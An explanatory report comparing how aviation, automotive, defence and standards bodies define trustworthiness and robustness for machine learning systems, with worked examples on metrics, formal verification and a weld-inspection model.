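# What industrial AI programmes mean by robustness, confidence and explainability, and why their definitions differ

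## Who defines the terms, and what a definition has to do

Robustness, confidence and explainability are properties that engineers and regulators look for in a machine learning system before they allow it into an aircraft, a car, a factory or a weapon. Roughly, a robust system keeps working when its inputs change. Confidence is a measure of how far to rely on a single answer or on the whole system. An explainable system gives answers that people can understand. Most specialists would accept these rough definitions, but testing a product requires exact ones, and those differ between organisations.

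### What a trained model is, and what certification is

The French carmaker Renault tried out a system that checks the welds on vehicle frames (IRT SystemX, *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods*, 2024). To build such a system with machine learning, developers collect images of welds, people label each image as good or bad, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model's answers match the labels as closely as possible. The result is a function that takes an image of a weld and classifies it as good or bad, without a programmer having to write a rule for each kind of defect.

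*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes several reasons why that function can differ from the right one. The family of functions that the developers chose may contain nothing close enough. Because the images are only a sample, the function that fits them best may not be the best for welds in general. The algorithm may also settle on parameters that are not the best even for the sample.

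Engineers show that conventional aircraft software is safe largely by tracing each requirement, written as a "shall" statement, to the lines of code that carry it out. A weld model can also have a requirement, for instance that it miss no more than one bad weld in a thousand, but engineers can't trace it to particular parameters, because none corresponds to a requirement on its own. Testers of conventional software also measure how much of the code their tests have run. This measure is worthless for a neural network, according to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, because every unit takes some part in every answer and one test case can therefore give 100 percent coverage. They add that the model does give consistent answers to similar inputs. But its logic comes from correlations in data, whereas conventional safety methods,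 in the words of the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, "assume that a designer can explain every aspect of the system design".

Certification is a formal decision by an authorised body that a product or process meets stated requirements. Delseny and colleagues describe how industries approach it differently. In aviation, development assurance levels run from E to A, the strictest, and a system whose failure would have worse consequences needs a stricter level. In European rail, an independent assessor examines the safety case, and a new system can be accepted if it is shown to be at least as safe as a comparable existing one. In the car industry, the whole vehicle type must conform to regulations, but individual equipment is not certified. Manufacturers voluntarily adopt industrial standards such as ISO 26262, which covers failures of electronics and software.

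Most existing standards are process-based, meaning that the manufacturer provides assurance by following a prescribed development process. The alternative is property-based certification, in which the manufacturer shows that the product has a set of named properties. Definitions matter much more in this approach because they determine what the manufacturer has to show. Delseny and colleagues expect certification to combine the two approaches, and they concede that nobody has yet agreed on a sufficient set of properties.

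Machine learning has entered certified aviation in a low-criticality role. Collins Aerospace and the FAA agreed on a means of compliance at level D for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to the pilot. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a research project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify more critical systems.

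### The organisations

The people who write the definitions work in research programmes, regulators, standards committees and inspection companies, often in more than one at once.

Confiance.ai was a French programme whose name translates as "trust" or "confidence". It began in 2021 with money from the state investment plan France 2030. Its thirteen founders included Airbus, Renault, Safran and Thales, and more than fifty partners took part, according to IRT SystemX's *Towards the engineering of trustworthy AI applications for critical systems* (2024). They produced an engineering method and a catalogue of software tools, with separate groups of tools for robustness, explicability and uncertainty. The news site ActuIA reported that the programme ended in September 2024. The European Trustworthy AI Association, a non-profit launched in 2025, now maintains and extends the programme's tools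 and guidelines.

DEEL (Dependable and Explainable Learning) is a French-Canadian research project. Its certification workgroup, which included members from aviation, rail and car companies, wrote *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* about the properties a machine learning system would need for certification. Definitions in this field differ despite considerable overlap between the people involved in the various bodies. Juliette Mattioli of Thales, who later presided over Confiance.ai's steering committee, reviewed the DEEL paper, as did Guillaume Soudain of EASA.

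The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decide what is allowed to fly. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe EASA as working from the top down, starting with guidance and terminology, and the FAA as working from the bottom up, one application at a time. EASA has since proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act. The Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) dates that proposal to 10 November 2025.

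Both regulators take part in a joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International (as G-34) and EUROCAE (as WG-114). Since 2019 the committee has worked on a common aviation standard, ED-324/ARP6983. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the document as a draft due on 31 December 2026, six months later than the target in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and only up to level C. Its unit of assurance is the machine learning constituent, a bounded set of models and the data processing they need.

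In defence, the European Defence Agency's working group on trustworthy AI (TAID) has compiled a list of properties, published as an annex to its *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025). Every entry has a definition, and many also have a reference and a metric.

ISO sets international standards for industry and the IEC sets them for electrical technology. Their joint committee, JTC 1, handles information technology. In 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on AI safety in road vehicles. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issues a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, and Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology publishes a guideline on machine learning quality. In Germany, the car industry's KI-Absicherung project worked on a safety argument for software that detects pedestrians. TÜV Austria, an inspection company, and researchers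 in Linz have drawn up an audit scheme for machine learning.

### Trust and trustworthiness

All these bodies use the word "trustworthy", and many of them don't consistently distinguish it from "trust". Philosophers do distinguish the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property, so either can exist without the other. Trust usually has three parts, as in "A trusts B to do X". For example, a pilot may trust an altitude adviser only about altitudes. Many philosophers would hesitate to call even that trust, because they think trust can be betrayed, whereas a broken alarm clock can only disappoint. Engineers use the word more loosely to mean reliance, whether or not it is justified.

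*Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to machines. It defines trust as a state of mind in which the user believes the system will behave as expected in a risky or uncertain situation. A system is trustworthy in a given situation if it meets the user's requirements there. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's trustworthiness. For example, an operator who accepts every verdict from a poor weld checker trusts it too much. If the checker is good, re-inspecting every weld shows too little trust.

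The ISO/IEC definition of trustworthiness comes closest to being shared. An advisory group of ISO/IEC JTC 1 collected existing material, looked for common elements and proposed a wording that ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022) still uses: "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". Confiance.ai's researchers adopted it, according to *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment* (Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues, 2023).

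The last four words matter if the weld checker meets every requirement but no one can check that it does. It is then trustworthy by Liebherr and colleagues' definition but not by the ISO/IEC one. The ISO/IEC definition is the useful one for certification, because an authority can act only on what someone can show. Its weak point is the phrase "stakeholders' expectations", since stakeholders may expect different things from the same model. A plant manager may expect that no bad weld leaves the line, while the operator expects few false alarms, and the model can meet one expectation without meeting the other.

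Standards that use the same term may define it differently. *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, an online collection of standard definitions, has several entries for "autonomy" from ISO/IEC documents alone. In one, an autonomous system can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside control. In another, it can work for sustained periods without human intervention. A weld checker with frozen parameters that runs unattended for a month is autonomous only by the second definition.

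### Definition, metric, threshold and evidence

Some apparent disagreements over a definition are actually about the metric, the threshold or the evidence. A definition states what an attribute is. A metric turns test results into a number that represents the attribute. A threshold is the number a system has to reach, and evidence is the test records and analyses offered to show that it does.

The TAID list, for example, defines availability as "being accessible and usable on demand by an authorized entity". The metric is mean time to failure divided by the sum of mean time to failure and mean time to recovery. The entry has no threshold, so a buyer would have to choose one, say 0.98. The evidence might be a year of maintenance logs.

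One system might fail on average every 1,000 hours and take 10 hours to recover, while another fails every 10 hours and recovers in 6 minutes. Both score 0.990 and pass. But if failures come at a constant average rate, the chance of completing a 12-hour mission without a failure is about 99 percent for the first system and 30 percent for the second. A commander who reads the definition as "there whenever I need it" would accept the first and refuse the second. The metric is a fair summary of the share of time in service, which is only part of what the definition covers.

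Different metrics can also share a name. Suppose the weld checker sees 1,000 welds, 20 of them bad. It flags 10, all of them bad, and passes the rest. In machine learning, precision is the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly, so here it is 10 out of 10, or 1.0. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has used "precision" for how closely a model's outputs agree with the expected outputs. If agreement means the share of matching answers, precision is 990 out of 1,000, or 0.99. If the threshold is 0.995, the model passes under the first definition and fails under the second. Neither figure measures the share of bad welds that the model caught, which is called recall and is only 0.5 here. Specialists also confuse precision with recall. Mattioli and colleagues say that a precision near 1 means the model missed no true positives, but that describes recall.

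Mattioli and colleagues say that trustworthiness as a whole can't be measured in the strict sense of comparing a physical quantity with a reference. They propose scoring each attribute, converting the scores to a common scale from 0 to 1, and combining them according to stakeholders' preferences. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum, but this lets a high score on one attribute offset a low score on another. With equal weights, a model that scores 0.9 on accuracy and 0.2 on robustness gets 0.55, the same as one that scores 0.55 on both. Mattioli and colleagues' own objection is that a weighted sum treats the attributes as independent when they often interact. They suggest a formula that allows for interactions, though this part of their work was unfinished in 2023.

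### The operational design domain

No system works everywhere, so a definition needs a boundary. The usual one is the operational design domain (ODD), the stated set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. The idea is well established in automated driving. ISO 34503, a road-vehicle standard cited in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), specifies how to write an ODD. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping, as first adopted in 2020, provides an example by limiting use to roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, at no more than 60 km/h.

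An ODD for the weld checker might list the camera, the range of lighting and the types of joint. Several definitions depend on the ODD. Liebherr and colleagues call a system trustworthy without qualification only when it is trustworthy in every situation inside its ODD. In the TAID list, a data set is complete when it covers the ODD sufficiently.

The FAA, as Bezzecchi and colleagues report, goes further and calls a model's output "intended behaviour" for inputs inside the ODD and "unintended behaviour" for inputs outside it. Taken literally, this means that failing to detect a bad weld under normal factory lighting is intended behaviour. Most engineers would call it an error, so a reader who moves between documents has to notice which meaning each one uses.

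### Four questions for every definition

A reader can compare definitions by asking the same questions about each: what the property belongs to, what change it withstands or what purpose it serves, how people measure it, and who judges the result.

A definition has to specify what the property belongs to, which could be a single prediction, a trained model, the whole system around it, the process that produced it or the company that sells it. ISO/IEC want their vocabulary to apply to products, services, technologies and organisations. In aviation the choice is still disputed. EASA's central concept, learning assurance, is a set of planned actions to find and correct errors in the learning process. But the FAA has raised concerns that the draft ED-324/ARP6983 focuses on the development process instead of evaluating the model that flies.

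A definition has to specify against what change, or for what purpose, a property holds. The DEEL workgroup defines resilience as the ability to continue operating while an error or fault has occurred, whereas the TAID Working Group defines it as the ability to recover quickly after an incident. A system that shuts down at every fault and restarts within two seconds is therefore resilient in the TAID sense but not in DEEL's, while one that runs for hours in a degraded state with a dead sensor is resilient only in DEEL's.

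Some definitions include no way to measure the property. The TAID entries for autonomy, sustainability and observability have "None" under metrics. Such a definition can still guide a designer, but two laboratories that tested the same system against it could reach different verdicts.

A definition has to specify who judges whether a system meets it. Some attributes, including usability and interpretability, depend on human judgement from the start, as Mattioli and colleagues acknowledge, so the result depends partly on who judges. Even where the metric is a number, somebody has to decide whether the number is good enough. In aviation the authority decides. In rail the authority relies on the opinion of an independent expert, who may ask for more evidence. Delseny and colleagues use "certification" broadly enough that it need not involve an outside body. At Renault the judges were the quality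 managers, who were reluctant to use the weld checker at stations where an operator monitored quality, especially for critical welds, although it had already proved feasible.

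## Robustness as an output that stays the same when the input changes slightly

Under one family of definitions, a model is robust if small changes to its input leave its output the same. Suppose the weld checker receives two images of the same weld, taken a moment apart, and camera noise has made a few pixels slightly brighter in the second. If the checker passes the weld on the first image and rejects it on the second, an engineer can tell that one of the verdicts is wrong without knowing which.

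This definition is exact, because once engineers have fixed an input and the largest change they allow, the model either has the property or lacks it. Checking it requires no labels, so engineers can test the model on every image the factory camera has taken, including those no inspector has looked at. For many networks, a computer program can also prove that the property holds for every allowed change. Ordinary testing can't do this because there are too many possible images. For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and if each can go up by one brightness step, go down by one or stay the same, the number of possible images has 1,466 digits.

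### The local definition

In the version that Mattioli and colleagues give for Confiance.ai, a model is locally robust at an input x if

for every x′: d(x, x′) ≤ δ implies M(x) = M(x′).

Here M is the model, x is one input from the data, and x′ is an altered version of it. The function d measures the distance between x and x′, and δ (delta) is the largest distance allowed. In the weld example, x is one photograph, and the model must give the same verdict on every image within δ of it.

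The DEEL white paper, by Delseny and colleagues, calls a model robust if its responses to inputs in a small "neighbourhood" of a given input are "similar or identical" to the original response. The word "similar" makes this definition looser than the Confiance.ai formula. Suppose the checker produces a score between 0 and 1 and passes any weld that scores above 0.5. If one image scores 0.51 and its neighbour 0.49, the scores are similar but the verdicts differ. An engineer who applies the DEEL wording to the scores can therefore accept a model that fails the Confiance.ai formula applied to the verdicts. Elsewhere, the white paper uses a strict version that requires the same label for every input within δ.

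Neither version specifies a distance measure. Delseny and colleagues stress that the measure is the analyst's choice, not a property of the world. Even a very small model can show how much robustness depends on that choice.

### One model, one input, two verdicts

For example, a classifier with two inputs, a and b, might compute 2a − b and answer "good" if the result is positive and "bad" otherwise. At the point (1, 1) the result is 1, so the answer is "good". Robustness at this point depends on how far the inputs can move before the answer changes.

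Suppose each input may move separately by up to t. In the worst case, a falls by t and b rises by t, which gives 2(1 − t) − (1 + t) = 1 − 3t. This reaches zero at t = 1/3, so the safe distance is 1/3.

The change can also be measured as the straight-line distance from (1, 1) to the new point. The shortest distance to the boundary, where 2a − b = 0, is then 1/√(2² + 1²) = 1/√5, or about 0.447.

If the requirement is δ = 0.4, the classifier fails by the first measure and passes by the second. At the point (0.6, 1.4), neither input has moved by more than 0.4, but the result is −0.2, so the answer is now "bad". The straight-line distance to that point is about 0.566, so it is outside the neighbourhood under the second measure.

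Specialists write the first measure as L∞ and the second as L2. *A.I. Robustness*, a survey of around 370 papers by Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, also describes L0, which counts how many input values have changed, regardless of how much. A sticker on a weld changes a few pixels by a lot, so it is a small change by L0 and a large one by L∞.

The gap between the measures widens as the number of inputs grows. In an image of 150,528 numbers, changing every number by 1/255 of the brightness range gives a straight-line distance of about 1.52. Changing a single number from zero to full brightness gives a distance of only 1. A person would hardly notice the first change but might well notice the second. Delseny and colleagues list finding a good measure of similarity between images as an open problem, so a requirement that gives δ without naming the measure is incomplete.

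### From one input to all of them

A local proof concerns one photograph, but a factory needs assurance about photographs that haven't been taken yet. Requiring the same output for every pair of inputs no more than δ apart is far too strong a condition, although it is the obvious way to extend the proof.

Any two inputs p and q in an input space without gaps can be connected by a series of steps no longer than δ. The strict definition doesn't allow the output to change at any step, so M(p) = M(q), and the model must give every input the same answer. In the small classifier above, ten steps of 0.1 lead from (1, 1), which is "good", to (0, 1), which is "bad", so the output must change between two neighbouring points along the way. A smaller δ only increases the number of steps. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) reaches the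 same conclusion from the boundary between two classes, where arbitrarily close inputs get different answers. The argument fails only if a gap wider than δ separates the classes, as it would if borderline welds never occurred.

Mattioli and colleagues avoid the problem with a looser formula. For all x and x′ in the data D, if d(x, x′) ≤ δ, then M(x) → M(x′), where the arrow means that one output converges smoothly towards the other. If a distance s between outputs exists, engineers can check that s(M(x), M(x′)) < ε for a chosen small number ε. A model can satisfy this without being constant, because small changes in output can add up over many steps. But with ε = 0.05, scores of 0.51 and 0.49 pass even though a threshold of 0.5 would give them different verdicts. The formula also requires both x and x′ to belong to D. If D is a finite set of photographs and no two of them lie within δ of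 each other, every model satisfies the formula, however erratic. Mattioli and colleagues concede that the condition may be hard or impossible to verify in practice.

The DEEL white paper uses "global" robustness differently, to cover the effect of several deviations at once, including design choices such as training settings. In the paper's list of properties, however, the term means performing the intended function despite abnormal or unknown inputs. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) reports that researchers have no agreed definition of global robustness.

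A useful model can satisfy a global definition of robustness only if the definition exempts inputs near the boundary between classes. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) exempts them by adding an extra answer, which the model gives when it can't certify an input. Others use the confidence score, the number a model attaches to a prediction to show how likely it is to be right. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) requires every neighbour of a high-confidence input to get the same class as that input. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) has a similar rule, but measures confidence as the winning class's lead over the runner-up.

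Athavale and colleagues consider even this too strict. They forbid different answers only when the model is confident about both inputs. Suppose a model labels a picture of a dog "dog" with 95 percent confidence and a slightly altered copy "cat" with 60 percent. If the user rejects every answer below 80 percent, the second answer does no harm because it is discarded.

They show the difference with a model that has one input, x, and answers A when x is positive and B when it is negative. Its confidence in A is eˣ/(1 + eˣ), which reaches 0.75 at x = 1.10. By symmetry, its confidence in B reaches 0.75 at x = −1.10. Let the confidence threshold be 0.75 and the distance 1.5. The model fails the one-sided rule because it confidently answers A at 1.1 but answers B at −0.4, which is 1.5 away. It passes the two-sided rule because its confident A and B answers are at least 2.2 apart.

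These relaxed definitions depend on how the model computes its confidence. If a developer multiplies x by ten inside the confidence formula, every answer stays the same, but confident As and Bs are only 0.22 apart and the model fails the two-sided rule as well. Dividing x by ten instead puts them 22 apart. A developer can therefore pass the test by making the model less confident, without correcting any answers. But more answers then fall below the threshold and go to a human inspector, so a buyer should ask what share of inputs the guarantee covers.

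### Proofs and failed attacks

A formal verifier is a program that tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a region. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes the usual approach as a search for a counterexample, an input in the region that violates the property. Showing that no counterexample exists proves the property.

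The simplest method uses intervals. In the two-input classifier, let a and b each lie between 0.7 and 1.3. Then 2a is at least 1.4 and b is at most 1.3, so 2a − b is at least 0.1. This shows that the answer is "good" for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region, without testing them individually.

Over a network's many layers, the intervals become too wide. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example with two inputs between −1 and 1. One unit computes their sum and another their difference, and the next layer adds the two results. The second input cancels out, so the true range is −2 to 2. But an interval method doesn't track how the two results are related, so it computes a range of −4 to 4. If the property holds for outputs up to 3, the method can't confirm it and returns "unknown". The method is still sound, meaning it never reports a false property as proved.

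More advanced tools track these relations between units. If that isn't enough, a complete verifier splits the region into parts and checks each one separately. Given unlimited time, it always reaches an answer, but the number of parts can grow exponentially. For networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

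Attack-based testing is an alternative that needs less computation. A program searches within the allowed distance of an input for a change that alters the model's output. Finding one shows that the model is not robust at that input, but a counterexample may still exist if the search finds none, as Delseny and colleagues point out.

A failed attack search can be badly misleading, because a counterexample may still exist. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on a set of 60 problems containing counterexamples that the designers deliberately hid from standard attack searches. The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, found 45 of these counterexamples, while SuperSimple, a baseline tool that relies on a standard attack search to find them, found none.

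Proofs and attacks work well together because proofs give a lower limit on the share of inputs at which a model is robust and attacks give an upper limit. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses the upper limit from attacks to show how much a verifier could still improve.

The software that produces these proofs can have bugs, though. In the main track of the 2026 competition, the fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one. Many verifiers also model the network with exact arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds its numbers, so a result very close to the boundary can change with the hardware. Ladner and colleagues name a long-term goal of producing proofs that a separate program can check, and an assessor would have good reason to ask for them.

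ISO and IEC deal with both kinds of evidence in their 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods and sets out a workflow in which the assessor states the robustness goals, plans and runs the tests, and analyses and interprets the results. Part 2, a standard from 2023, covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods, and lists stability over a stated set of inputs as one of the properties to prove. Neither part sets a value of δ or a pass mark for all products, so two manufacturers can follow the series and prove quite different things.

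### How large a network can be

Delseny and colleagues (2021) identified scale as a major problem for formal verification, since published work mostly dealt with small networks. Verification tools have since been tested on much larger ones. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools on problems that included VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN won again. A year later, thirteen tools competed. The runner-up, Vibecheck, scored within 3 percent of the winner, and its developers had built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

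The results of α,β-CROWN in 2026, as Ladner and colleagues report them, show that the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty:

| Network | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts (Collins Aerospace) | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
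| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifiers of the ResNet type | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The shares partly reflect how the problems were selected. The designers of the transformer and ResNet problems removed the cases that a simple method could already prove, so the shares understate what a verifier can do on ordinary images. Some of the VGG-16 problems, on the other hand, let only a single pixel change. Transformers are also harder because they contain more complicated operations than ReLU, and the designers had to remove layers to make them usable. A different tool, ACT, reported that it had proved all 200 transformer properties. But the designers had also removed nearly all the images with known counterexamples, so this set of problems would rarely reveal a false proof.

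Outside the competition, *Veriphi* (2026) reports a test on a model with 105.8 million parameters that plans logistics for Airbus's Beluga transport aircraft. The verifier proved the model robust to changes of up to 5 percent in the problem data for 4 of 10 sampled problems. Memory also limits verification. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights of a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units take up about 4 gigabytes, before the verifier stores any working data.

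Global proofs are much further behind, because the verifier has to analyse two inputs at once. Athavale and colleagues report that the previous state of the art handled 15 ReLU units. Their tool handles a layer of 500, or six layers of 50, with up to 561 inputs. This is enough for a model that recognises what the wearer of a device is doing, but far from enough for one that processes camera images.

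These proofs often cover only tiny changes. On one set of problems about a moving indoor camera, α,β-CROWN settled 99 of 100 cases, but the camera moved by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. A camera on a factory robot shakes more than that. Replacing the camera with a different model, or letting dust build up on the lens, would change the images even more, and engineers usually treat such changes under a different definition of robustness.

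### Stable and wrong

Mattioli and colleagues start from an IEEE glossary that defines a robust system as one that can "function correctly" despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions. Their formulas, however, require only that the output stay the same, not that it be correct. By these formulas, a weld checker that answers "good" to every image is perfectly robust, both locally and globally, even though it lets every bad weld through.

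Defenders of the definition reply that it leaves out accuracy deliberately. Accuracy is a separate attribute with its own metrics, and an engineer who keeps the two apart can see which one has failed. Delseny and colleagues state that robustness is not enough to ensure that a system works well. Vorobyov and Ilyushin test both properties together by requiring the correct class at every point of the neighbourhood. The share of test images that meet this condition is called the certified accuracy. Measuring it requires labelled images, whereas testing robustness alone does not.

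Ladner and colleagues report accuracy and certified accuracy for two versions of a network that sorts small images into ten classes, where each number in an image may change by up to 2/255 of the brightness range. The standard version classifies 83.54 percent of images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66.04 percent. The wider version reaches 85.37 and 60.28 percent. These results don't yet show which network is more robust, because the verifier ran out of time on 14.33 percent of the images for the wider network and 6.58 percent for the standard one. If all the undecided images were verified as robust, certified accuracy would rise to 74.61 percent for the wider network and 72.62 percent for the standard one. A certificate that gave only the certified accuracy would not show how many images were undecided.

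Requiring the output to match the correct label as well doesn't entirely resolve the objection that a checker which always answers "good" counts as robust. If 20 of 1,000 welds are bad, that checker has a certified accuracy of 98 percent but a recall of zero, because it finds none of the bad welds.

Some small changes should alter the answer. A hairline crack, for example, may occupy only a few pixels. If δ is so large that the neighbourhood of a sound weld includes a cracked one, a model that is robust in this sense must miss the crack. The distance formula can't distinguish a crack from camera noise, so someone who knows welds has to choose a δ and a distance measure that separate the two.

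### Deliberate attacks: robustness or security

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input chosen to make the model err. The local definition covers every x′ within δ, whether noise or an attacker produced it, so researchers who use this definition tend to treat attacks as a robustness problem. Tocchetti and colleagues divide the field into adversarial robustness and natural robustness, which concerns things like sensor noise.

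Regulators and standards bodies often treat deliberate attacks as a matter of cybersecurity rather than robustness. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have both, but lists inputs designed to cause a mistake under cybersecurity, alongside tampering with training data. The aviation committee has left information security out of the first issue of ED-324/ARP6983. ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, covers attacks on AI separately in EN 304 223, which sets baseline cybersecurity requirements. The DEEL workgroup puts cybersecurity outside its scope but still discusses malicious inputs under robustness, excluding only attacks on the training data and attempts to copy the model.

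The boundary matters because the two sides may accept different evidence. For the earlier classifier, 2a − b at (1, 1), suppose each input can vary by up to 0.4. If the inputs vary randomly and independently, with all values in that range equally likely, the answer changes in 1 case out of 64, or about 1.6 percent. A safety engineer who requires at least 98 percent of answers to stay the same would pass the model. But an attacker who can choose the values changes the answer every time, so the engineer's probability, which assumes random variation, does not apply.

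A formal proof covers the worst case, so it serves safety and security assessors equally well, whereas test results with random noise serve only safety assessors. A manufacturer that has followed ED-324/ARP6983 and tested with noise must therefore look for guidance on attacks in another document, and may find that its test evidence is of little use there.

Security is also worth keeping separate from robustness, because proofs of local robustness don't cover an attacker who makes changes larger than δ, such as putting a sticker on the part, or who corrupts the training images. Defending against these attacks requires access controls, checks on where data came from and monitoring in service, which are the work of a security team. Inputs altered within δ concern both robustness and security, so a certification plan has to state which team will supply the evidence for them.

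## Robustness as performance that holds when conditions change

Fog, a worn sensor or dust on the lens usually changes a camera image by far more than the δ in a proof of local robustness. Under a second family of definitions, therefore, a system is robust if it still does its job well enough when conditions change. Engineers measure this over many inputs, usually as the share of correct answers, instead of comparing one input with its neighbours.

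One argument for this view is that it addresses what buyers need to know. A factory that buys a weld checker needs to know whether it will still find bad welds when the lamps age, the camera wears, or the company installs the same system at a new plant. Whether two nearly identical photographs get the same score matters much less. Another argument is that this kind of robustness can be measured in units that a safety assessment can use. Engineers can put the number of bad welds missed per thousand in dusty air directly into a risk calculation, which they can't do with a proof about one photograph.

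A model can be robust under one of the two families of definitions and not under the other. Suppose a checker classifies 920 of 1,000 photographs correctly. When an engineer blurs the photographs, 50 of the correct classifications become wrong and 50 of the wrong ones become right. Accuracy is still 92 percent, so the checker is robust if robustness means maintaining performance. But an engineer who defines robustness as unchanged output would reject it, because it changed its classification of one photograph in ten. If the 50 new errors are missed cracks and the 50 corrected ones were false alarms, the checker has also become more dangerous, even though its accuracy is the same.

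### How the wordings differ

The IEEE glossary defines robustness as correct function despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions. This works well for conventional software, which can check for an invalid input such as a letter in a number field. Few images are invalid in that sense. If a lamp fails and a photograph comes out black, the file still has the right format, and the model will classify it like any other. The property list by Delseny and colleagues covers this case under "unknown" inputs.

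ISO and IEC define robustness in terms of a level of performance instead of correct function. Bayram and Ahmed (2024), in *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning in Production*, quote an ISO/IEC report that defines it as the ability to maintain that level "under any condition". The TAID Working Group, which cites ISO/IEC 22989, writes "under any circumstances". NIST's framework uses "under a variety of circumstances", and EASA uses "under all foreseeable conditions".

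These phrases set different tests. Suppose a runway camera system performs as well in rain and at dusk as it does on a clear day, but not in fog. It could meet NIST's wording, because it keeps its performance under a variety of circumstances. It fails the ISO/IEC wording, because "any" allows no exceptions. Whether it meets EASA's wording depends on whether fog was foreseeable, as it is at most airports.

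"Level of performance" is ambiguous as well. It could mean the level the system reaches in good conditions or a level that somebody has specified. The TAID definition adds "as intended by their developers", which suggests a specified level. The other wordings could mean either.

### A limit on the drop or a floor

Model A classifies 98 percent of clean test images correctly and 91 percent of images with dust and blur. Model B scores 92 percent on the clean images and 90 percent on the dusty, blurred ones. If a rule limits the drop to five percentage points, B passes with a drop of two points and A fails with a drop of seven. If the rule instead requires at least 90.5 percent on the dusty, blurred images, A passes and B fails.

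For most purposes the floor is the better rule. A is more accurate than B on both kinds of image, so it makes fewer errors whatever the mix. A developer can also meet a limit on the drop by making a model worse. If A got only 95 percent of the clean images right, its drop would shrink to four points and it would pass, although it would make 30 more errors per thousand clean images and perform no better in dust.

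A limit on the drop is useful when other parts of a plant depend on a steady error rate. Over 1,000 welds, A's errors rise from 20 to 90 when dust builds up, while B's rise from 80 to 100. If most of the errors are false alarms, a team just large enough to recheck A's alarms on a clean day would have several times the work on a dusty one. The plant could instead plan for A's error rate in dust, if someone has measured it. A test report should therefore give accuracy both with and without dust, so that a reader can apply either rule, because a reader can't tell from the drop alone whether a model meets a floor.

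### Stability, correctness and robustness in aviation

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, separates stability from robustness. In it, EASA calls a trained model stable if small changes to the input cause only small changes to the output:

‖x′ − x‖ < δ implies ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε.

This is close to the looser of the Confiance.ai formulas for robustness. An applicant who brings EASA a proof that outputs barely change within δ has therefore shown what EASA calls stability, even if the tool used has "robustness" in its name. EASA also defines stability for the learning algorithm, which means that training on slightly different data should produce much the same model. This is a property of the development process, so an engineer can't establish it by examining one finished model.

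EASA divides the robustness of a machine learning constituent into two parts. The first is generalisation, which means that the model performs about as well on new data as on its training data. The second is robustness in adverse conditions, which include rare and extreme cases, inputs unlike the training data, and inputs that someone has altered to cause an error. EASA gives snow and fog as examples of such conditions for a camera system.

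*MLEAP*, a 2024 summary of research for EASA by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, explains the split by type of input, with stability concerning regular inputs and robustness concerning adverse ones. ISO/IEC put both under robustness, since "any" condition includes regular ones. EASA separates the two less neatly in its own test guidance. It asks applicants to check stability in normal cases, in edge cases, which are rare in one respect, and in corner cases, which are rare in several respects at once. Its guidance on robustness includes the same edge and corner cases.

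The draft aviation standard ED-324/ARP6983 separates model correctness from model robustness differently. In draft 5b, from which the TAID Working Group takes its entry for "model correctness", a correct model maintains its level of performance under all nominal conditions within the operational design domain. Nominal conditions are those that model robustness does not cover, so engineers must decide which of the two properties each condition belongs to.

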